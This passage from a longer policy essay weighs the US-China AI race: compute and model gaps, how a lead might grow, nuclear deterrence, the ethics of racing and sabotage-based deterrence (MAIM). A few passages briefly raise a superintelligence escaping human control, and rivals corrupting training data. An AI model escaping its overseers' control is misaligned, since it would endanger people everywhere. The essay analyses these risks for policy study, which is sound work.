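Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips. In May, Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026) reached nearly the same figure for this year in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* They work at Epoch AI, a research group that makes neither chips nor models. They expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 6 million, and Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total comes to about 4% of Nvidia's. They think Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030, because export controls keep the machines that print the densest chips out of China.

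Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

But besides using Huawei's chips, Chinese companies smuggle in Nvidia chips and rent others abroad. The Russian site ServerNews, in *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026), cites the South China Morning Post's estimate that China has access to foreign cloud computing equivalent to a million H100s this year. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and a million of them roughly equal all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Anthropic cites a study that estimates America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if Washington tightened its controls. If Washington loosened them, the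 gap could shrink quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Epoch AI has also compared individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought satellite photographs of the site and estimated its computers' maximum power use from the size and number of the cooling units. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. In November they put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100s, about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s means Horinger could have anywhere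 from 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exactly right. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects growth to 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

China looks much stronger when analysts count electricity instead of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data centres by the end of this year and China more than 24. Their count includes data centres that do no AI work, and they note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

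### Months behind in models

China's models are not much worse than America's, even though China has so few chips. Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are in percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% and called it the lowest on record, though Stanford's figure was already slightly lower. These percentages can be consistent with a gap of seven months, because gaining a few points on a hard test can take months of work. Reports also differ on whether the gap is narrowing. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote in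 July that China was catching up, while in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that the gap could reach nine months.

Analysts disagree about the gap partly because they convert test scores into months in different ways. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains that analysts can match the Chinese model to the American model scoring just above it, which makes the gap look too short, or to the one scoring just below it, which makes the gap look too long. A better method is to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines, though this still leaves out models that companies have built but not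 released.

Several of these sources have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for export controls. Its case is strongest if China is far behind in chips, which suggests that the controls work, but close behind in models, which makes tightening them urgent. China Daily belongs to a state that would like the controls to look useless. CFR's analysis argues for keeping them, and Everlyn and colleagues work for a firm that sells data on data centres. Epoch AI has less to gain and publishes its methods, so its estimates deserve the most weight.

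Anthropic's best-known figure, an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, is a forecast of what might happen if Washington closed the loopholes. Anthropic does not show how it converts an advantage in chips into a number of months. The record so far suggests that a large lead in chips brings a much smaller lead in models. Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia, yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Chan attributes this to smuggling, rented chips, copying and more efficient methods, such as designs that use only part of a model for each word. Closing the loopholes would widen the gap between models if loopholes are the main reason it is small, but might hardly change it if the main reason is efficiency.

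### How six months could become five years

A lead of a few months matters much more when progress is fast. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since autumn 2024. At that rate, a company six months ahead leads by 7 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That lead would widen if the company's AI systems then took over its research and made progress ten times as fast while its rival continued at the old pace.

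| What happens at the leading company | Leader's gain in six months | Rival's gain in six months | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stays steady | 7 points | 7 points | 7 points |
| Progress is ten times as fast for one month, then returns to normal | 17.5 points | 7 points | 17.5 points |
| Progress is ten times as fast for all six months | 70 points | 7 points | 70 points |

If progress is steady, the second company's customers get the same product half a year later. In the last row, the leader is 70 points ahead, which equals five years of progress at the old pace. The advance from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to its GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 was about 15 points.

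After six months, the rival reaches the point where the leader's research sped up. If the rival's research then speeds up tenfold too, the gap stops growing but stays at 70 points as long as both keep up that pace. Measured in time, the gap is six months throughout.

A short burst of progress has a less lasting effect. If each company gets only one fast month, the gap is 17.5 points when the rival's fast month begins and returns to 7 a month later. So a lead becomes overwhelming only if the fast period is long compared with the lead.

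Whether a tenfold speed-up is realistic is a matter of opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But research might run into limits. Experiments need chips, so a company with a million AI researchers might have more ideas than it could test. This would slow an intelligence explosion everywhere, but least in the country with the most chips.

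### Why nuclear weapons limit what a lead can do

Even with a five-year lead in AI, a country would have to overcome a rival great power's nuclear weapons before it could dominate that rival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global problems. Fear of retaliation will still limit what the leading country can impose on a nuclear rival unless AI undermines deterrence, in which case that country could threaten and coerce others as no state has before.

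Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find and disable an enemy's weapons. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He uses the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another one. Now the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, and has failed to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the one with the better army. He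 argues that this would still be true if AI gave one side extra wealth or better drones.

To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence could not know how likely it was to work. The defender could make it harder with cheap measures:

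- It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use printed code tables.
- It could build large numbers of decoys.
- It could choose where to move its forces by tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict without information about the toss.

A perfect missile shield would not be enough either. Russia responded to American missile defence by developing new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate government could also smuggle small bombs into the leading country's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

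Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or officers. But he objects to arguments that assume AI could have any power the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against every such power. If AI had such powers, he says, racing to get them would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them.

By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment by a factor of ten. The country leading in AI could then quickly build the sensors and weapons for a first strike, while a country with weaker AI struggled to build decoys and hide its launchers. LawAI, a group that studies AI and the law, takes Aschenbrenner's claim seriously but is unsure of it, because nuclear arsenals may prove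 quite resistant to AI.

Fearon has the better argument if the lead lasts only a year or two. The arsenals already exist, and an attacker would have to find nearly every weapon because the defender needs only a few to survive. His case is weaker if the leader's factories speed up as much as its research and stay ahead for a decade, because the defender also needs time to build decoys and new submarines.

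His argument also applies only to the nine countries with nuclear weapons. He accepts that better AI could help an army take land from a country without them, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Most countries would have to rely on a nuclear ally or on the AI leader's restraint. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't help much against gradual economic dependence, since no government could credibly threaten nuclear war because a foreign company had taken over its software industry. A country could therefore dominate most of the world even if it fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

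### Leading in what?

Bauschard points out that there are many ways to lead in AI, and one country may not lead in all of them. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more of its factories, cars and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to another, so a higher place on a general leaderboard would not be a serious advantage. China would have a serious advantage if its systems could break into American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

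Factories and armies also have to put a good idea into practice before it makes a country more powerful. If an AI invented a better way for swarms of drones to fight together, Fearon notes, people would still have to build production lines and reorganise military units. That would involve thousands of small decisions on which departments want different things, and more intelligence would not remove those conflicts. He thinks the most important military advantage may go to the country that best uses AI to improve its arms industry, which depends more on how well the country is governed than on whether it has the best model.

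China is strong in production. According to Chan, it added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, and its manufacturers may find it easier than American ones to produce robots in large numbers. The United States could therefore lead in models while China leads in drones. An intelligence explosion would help the United States less if limited factory capacity delayed every new design.

Software is the main exception, because a cyberattack doesn't require manufacturing anything. Anthropic thinks a government could start using a new AI ability to find software flaws or choose targets within weeks, so cyberattacks are the most likely way for a short lead to matter. Fearon thinks a large cyber advantage could greatly help an army, at least for a while, although he doesn't know if such an advantage is realistic. But finding software flaws also helps defenders, as Mythos helped Firefox,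 so the leader's own networks would probably become safer before its enemies' networks became defenseless.

Bauschard also asks people who expect AI to overcome all these obstacles why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI that powerful. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence beyond human control might itself dominate the world.

### How others catch up

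A rival can close a gap much faster by stealing the leader's work than by repeating it. In the example above, a spy who stole the leader's weights after six months would close a 70-point gap in one day. But the rival would still need chips to run the model. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute could run about a tenth as many copies, so its AI workforce would be just as intelligent but much smaller. It would also soon fall behind again unless it kept stealing or could do the next stage of research itself.

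Chinese companies can also copy American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic quotes a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, who said that Chinese labs do this to avoid investing in their own training data. Chan agrees that American companies should prevent distillation but thinks it can improve a model only so far. He points to Chinese research papers that American researchers acknowledge as original.

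The answer affects whether America could slow down without losing its lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's progress into what it achieves with its own chips, people and data, and what it gets from America by copying, smuggling or spying. They say Americans should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese models depend heavily on copying, their progress would slow too, because there would be fewer new American models to copy. If China's progress is mostly its own, each month of a pause would shrink the lead by nearly a month.

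Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open models have been four months behind the best private ones on average, or 8 points on its index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so the frontier has probably been moving faster this year. Anthropic says that Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open models, have begun to keep their best ones private, which would make open models less useful to everyone else. For now, an ability that appears in one private American model is likely to be available worldwide within a year.

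The leader can slow all of this by restricting access to its best models, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos only to selected partners. But the leader earns little money and gains no allies from a model that nobody outside can use, so protecting its lead this way would mean giving up some of the benefits of being ahead.

### The dispute over cryptography

Secrecy is even less reliable when others can make the same discovery, which became an issue in cryptography in the past two weeks. Most online security depends on mathematical puzzles that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Future quantum computers may be able to solve many of the current ones, so cryptographers have designed harder puzzles to replace them. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement that it had found an algorithm that could in theory solve some of these new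 puzzles. Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer, sees no immediate threat but thinks the finding is too important to dismiss.

The National Security Agency issued a separate warning soon afterwards, which Ben-Sasson sees as support for his view that preparing for quantum computers is urgent. *AI Threatens the Internet's Encryption* (Kahan, 2026) reports that large technology companies have joined the government's call to move faster to security standards for the quantum era. VandeHei reports that the administration has also asked AI companies to pause mathematical work that might help break encryption, but it is unclear whether all of them have done so.

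There is a reasonable case for a pause. Governments and banks need years to replace their encryption, and a hostile state that learned of a weakness first could read their messages in the meantime. The National Security Agency also spies on other countries, so it might want to keep a useful weakness secret.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing research into weaknesses in encryption. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, wants companies to disclose weaknesses carefully, but she says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If America stopped looking, others might find the same weaknesses and say nothing. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the findings show that today's encryption is failing, but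 she wants organisations to prepare defences they can change quickly. She co-founded an encryption company, Duality Technologies, and would benefit if organisations took this advice.

A country can lose a secret technical lead even if no one steals the secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a new kind of encryption, which the agency kept secret. Three researchers at MIT independently discovered the same method in 1977 and published it as RSA, which went on to protect much of the internet. Britain had the method to itself for only four years, as long as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted.

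A mathematical discovery is an extreme case, because it may fit on a few pages and anyone who understands it can use it. More than one frontier company has disclosed such findings, which suggests that they come easily once models are good enough. But the leading American companies have far more chips than any Chinese lab, so this shows only that a close competitor would soon catch up. A Chinese lab might need longer, perhaps a year if the gap between models stays about the same. An advantage in code-breaking can also end before any rival makes the discovery, if the targets change their encryption.

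The hardest parts of a lead to copy are physical, such as chip factories, power stations and data centres. They give America its best chance of staying ahead for several years, but China is building its own. To make its dominance permanent, the leader would have to stop everyone else from catching up while it was still ahead, either by withholding chips indefinitely or by force. The United States had a similar opportunity between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell urged it to threaten the Soviet Union with war, but it did not stop the Soviets from building a bomb.

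## Does keeping AI from a rival justify racing to build it?

Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war over a bomb it had not yet built. The argument for racing to keep AI from a rival is similar, because it justifies doing something dangerous now by what the rival might do later. Whether this is a good justification depends partly on ethics and partly on whether racing would make anyone safer.

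### Answering an attack and preventing one

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that a country may strike first if an enemy clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met this test in June 1967, when Egypt had massed troops near Israel's border and closed a strait to Israeli ships. He did not think a neighbour's growing strength alone justified an attack.

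David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) argues that wars would become much more common if every state could claim a right to prevent future threats. Any pair of rivals would have grounds to attack each other, and each would have more to fear because the other had the same right. Luban makes an exception for threats from rogue states, meaning those with a violent record or ideology that are also building up the means to attack.

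In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane propose a way to hold governments accountable for the predictions they use to justify preventive force. A government would first present its evidence to the UN Security Council or, if the council was deadlocked, to a coalition of democracies. An impartial panel would later check whether the threat had been real. The government would face penalties if it had not been; otherwise, states that had opposed the action would help pay for it. The proposal was published a year after the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

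A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people everywhere, most of whom threaten nobody. Building AI is not an attack, and a country doesn't normally need permission to develop a technology, but someone who puts bystanders at risk to protect himself needs good evidence that he is in danger. A Chinese plan to use a nearly finished superintelligence against the United States would be good evidence, and much stronger than the possibility that China will build one some day and misuse it. Buchanan and Keohane's penalties would be little use after a catastrophe, so outsiders would have to check the evidence before the race began.

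### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover took the excuse seriously because refusing the job does not prevent the harm if the same harm will follow either way. But he thought people who use the excuse often overlook side effects, such as encouraging others to do the same, who can then encourage still more people.

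The denial argument goes further than the scientist's excuse, since it holds that the other builder would be worse. It also depends on the United States using its lead to stop the Chinese project. A scientist who takes a post keeps anyone else from filling it, but an American superintelligence project would not by itself prevent a Chinese one.

The United States is harder to replace in AI development than a single scientist is on a large project. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because there was no German bomb to forestall, the project carried on without him. But American AI companies have most of the world's best chips, and Chinese companies learn from their models, so if the Americans slowed down together, the whole field would probably slow down somewhat. A single company can argue more plausibly than the country can that others would build advanced AI anyway, because it has competitors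 close behind.

### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese official could repeat the argument for keeping AI from a rival almost word for word. The United States has the best models, and its president wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that American advocates of a race give China and Russia clear reasons to worry about their security. Amodei, for example, has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If fear of a rival's AI justifies racing, both countries are justified, and each country's efforts will confirm the other's fears.

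Americans can reply that the two governments are not alike. But to show that the case for racing is stronger for the United States than for China, they need evidence that a neutral outsider would accept. It would help to show that China had started a crash programme when the United States had not, that China was more likely to use superintelligence for conquest, or that China would build it more carelessly. There is some evidence of this kind. China's government represses people in Xinjiang, its AI developers have published fewer safety tests, and no Chinese company could have taken its country's president to court as Anthropic did. But American elections and courts did not prevent the invasion of Iraq.

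Even if an American victory in an AI race would be better for the world, that alone doesn't show that anyone should start one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a moral case for racing, which requires a country's victory to be much better for the world, from a self-interested case, which requires only that racing be good for the country itself. They focus on the self-interested case because it is easier to defend, and argue that even this case fails.

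### Is China racing?

There is little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to get there first. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the rhetoric about the race and concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which self-interested groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats.

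In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed other signs that no race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open to everyone. The last sign has since weakened, because Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private.

There is also some evidence of a race. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used his plan to argue against an American halt. But Alibaba is one company, and its budget is small compared with its American competitors' budgets.

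Public statements can't settle the matter, because a government with a secret programme would also say little. American policy is also unclear. The US government talks of winning, yet it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. For now, the evidence falls well short of showing the clear hostile intent that Walzer requires, and it doesn't rule out that an American race would provoke a Chinese one.

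### How racing could backfire

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. The simplest is losing it, since spies could erase a lead of a few months.

Racing could also make war more likely even if nobody wanted one. Armies rushing to keep up would hand more decisions to machines, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of launch decisions, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating them, and a country that was falling behind might want something similar. AI is also hard to measure, because intelligence agencies can't count algorithms the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

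Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would attack a rival's AI programme directly. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. That might change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

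Katzke and Futerman think war is a serious danger, because they start from the racers' own premises. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only in one of three situations:

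- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race against it.
- The project stays secret. This is unlikely, because satellites can see large data centres and spies can track researchers.
- The rival expects to win. But then it must be so close behind that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse, because China can keep up if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to military force.

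They argue from the same premises that racers are likely to lose control. AI that improved gradually would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap. A sudden leap would also give developers the least time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

This is a good argument against anyone who accepts both premises, as Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker against people who expect AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, because they can want the United States to stay ahead without expecting China to bomb American data centres.

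*Against racing to AGI* adds that racing would undermine the safety research racers rely on. Much of that research consists of tests for whether a model is dangerous, which help only if developers are able to stop when a model fails. If racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers would also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next. Racers can reply that researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work, but point out that AI can't do much to speed up legislation or a treaty. Those would matter even if the technical work succeeded, because an AI that perfectly obeyed its owners could still help them seize power or frighten a rival into war.

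The choice between racing and restraint can be modeled as a game in which each outcome has a score. In the racers' view, a country gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them.

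Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three scores. They cut the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the risks, and the score for racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring dominance. They raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. A country now does best by copying its rival, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Only the order of the scores matters, and that order depends on the last change. Without that change, racing alone and mutual restraint would tie at 3. The change assumes that cooperation is feasible, which many supporters of racing deny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They consider that certainty unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

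### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to stop any country that tries to dominate the world with AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether or not the rival could control it, so the threatened country would sabotage the project before it was finished. They argue that if every government knows this, none will try to dominate. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

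A rival's sabotage would start quietly, with spies learning about the project and insiders or hackers then corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developers might never find out why the model was disappointing. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

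Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on the order of steps in any escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They do not expect the standoff to last for ever, but they think it would postpone superintelligence and give countries a reason to negotiate.

Critics doubt that deterrence through threats of sabotage would be stable. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the approach assumes that governments can recognise dangerous progress and stop it in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms do not depend on one large data centre, so sabotage could delay AI but not stop it for good. Security will also improve, and if hackers and insiders could no longer get in, missiles would be the only threat left. A country might then fire them at the wrong building because of a mistaken report.

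Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that deterrence with AI is unlike nuclear deterrence. They also question whether the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, since the two are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, and that no country would trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American one.

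A voluntary halt and deterrence by sabotage both require governments to know what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a halt partly because governments have no way to verify one. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. Governments that could see that much could probably also check whether a rival was keeping to a treaty.

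Sabotage is also a preventive use of force, so it needs the kind of justification Walzer and Luban discuss. Buchanan and Keohane's remedy would be hard to apply, because a government that secretly corrupts a training run does not present its evidence to anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964 without the two countries going to war.

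Other researchers want to make attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient, so that the country can deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Both proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if data centres remain easy to disable.

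### When self-interest favours a halt

Deterrence might make racing futile. Roussel and colleagues ask whether two countries might stop racing voluntarily. In their May 2026 model, each country chooses to race or to pause for safety. If a country wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. The right choice depends on how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe victory.

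Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low. By the model's formulas, both countries should race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each should pause whatever the other does. Between those figures, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

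The results are different when one country is well ahead. Suppose it would win 88% of races on equal terms. Once the catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the rival should keep racing until the catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, because rushing gives it a chance to overtake. A large lead can therefore make the leader more careful, but the rival may still race and risk catastrophe.

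Pausing reduces a country's chance of winning less in this model than it would in practice. A country that pauses in the model still has about an 18% chance of beating an equally capable racer, while a country that had really stopped would have no chance until it started again.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful, which would make a halt more likely. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Their evidence about the public is more convincing than their evidence about governments, since the current American administration says it wants dominance.

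### An illustration with two countries

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Two equally capable countries each decide whether to race or hold back. For each country, winning is worth +10, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both hold back, each gets 0. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 15% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. The table gives the average result for one country.

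| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0 | −9 − 0.1C |
| **Country races** | 9 − 0.1C | −0.15C |

The 9 is 10 multiplied by a lone racer's 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If both sides race, the gains from winning and the losses from losing cancel out, leaving only the 15% chance of catastrophe.

If the rival holds back, racing is better only if 9 − 0.1C is above 0, so C must be below 90. If the rival races, racing too is better only if −0.15C is above −9 − 0.1C, so C must be below 180. When C is below 90, racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be better off if neither raced. When C is between 90 and 180, each country does best by matching the other's choice. When C is above 180, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

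If C is 90, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing the race. Many people would think human extinction far worse than that. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and a government that believed it would set C no higher than 10 and race. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Someone who would take no more risk than that for a prize of 10 must set C at more than three million.

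If C is between 90 and 180, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. If C is 100, it should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will too. If C is 135, that threshold falls to one-third.

The answer also depends heavily on how much danger the second racer adds, which is Glover's question. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 11%, joining a determined racer would be worthwhile as long as C was below 900. If it raised the chance to 20%, joining would be worthwhile only if C was below 90.

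In the example, neither country counts the losses a catastrophe would cause in the rest of the world. The example values mutual restraint at 0, as if nobody lost anything by waiting for new medicines, and it ignores war, sabotage and the possibility of going slowly. It also assumes that both countries know the risks and agree about them, and that they choose only once, whereas real governments could watch each other and change course.

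Roussel and colleagues list several of these gaps as limitations of their own model. They add that more countries might join the race, and that the loser might carry on and build a superintelligence too. They also point out that a country is not a single decision-maker. A president who faces an election in four years may care more about quick results than about a disaster that might come later.

### What the racers reply

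Supporters of racing argue that nobody can verify whether a rival is holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues share this doubt, although they oppose a race for dominance. They think armed forces will want the abilities that a halt would forbid, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of developing them in secret.

Katzke and Futerman answer that verification does not have to be perfect. In their illustrative game, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With those scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), they suggest monitoring electricity use and construction, sending in independent auditors and building controls into chips.

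They also concede that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. Inspectors can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI, and AI is so widespread that close inspection would reveal other secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to control, because it would stand out from ordinary AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. This claim was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because companies that hope to build superintelligence train their commercial models in the same data centres. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a training run might produce. Better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make their job harder.

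Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it should build. An agreement would change this only if it lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

Advocates of racing, including Aschenbrenner, also argue that a secure lead gives the leader time to work on safety. That time could matter a great deal. In the two-country example, if a lead let a lone racer cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, racing alone would be worthwhile until C reached 190 instead of 90.

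But the country has to get the lead safely and then use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes both that China will not attack first and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that Washington will care about safety once it is ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is worried about losing control of superintelligence. Even when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, it was worried about what users might do with the model, not about the model escaping control.

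Amodei's plan to slow down companies in democracies while denying China chips avoids some of the dangers of haste. But China might still see the plan as an attempt to keep it permanently weaker. The United States could make its plans less threatening by sharing ways to keep AI under control, since it would gain nothing if China lost control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

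## Would a single controller endanger democracy at home?

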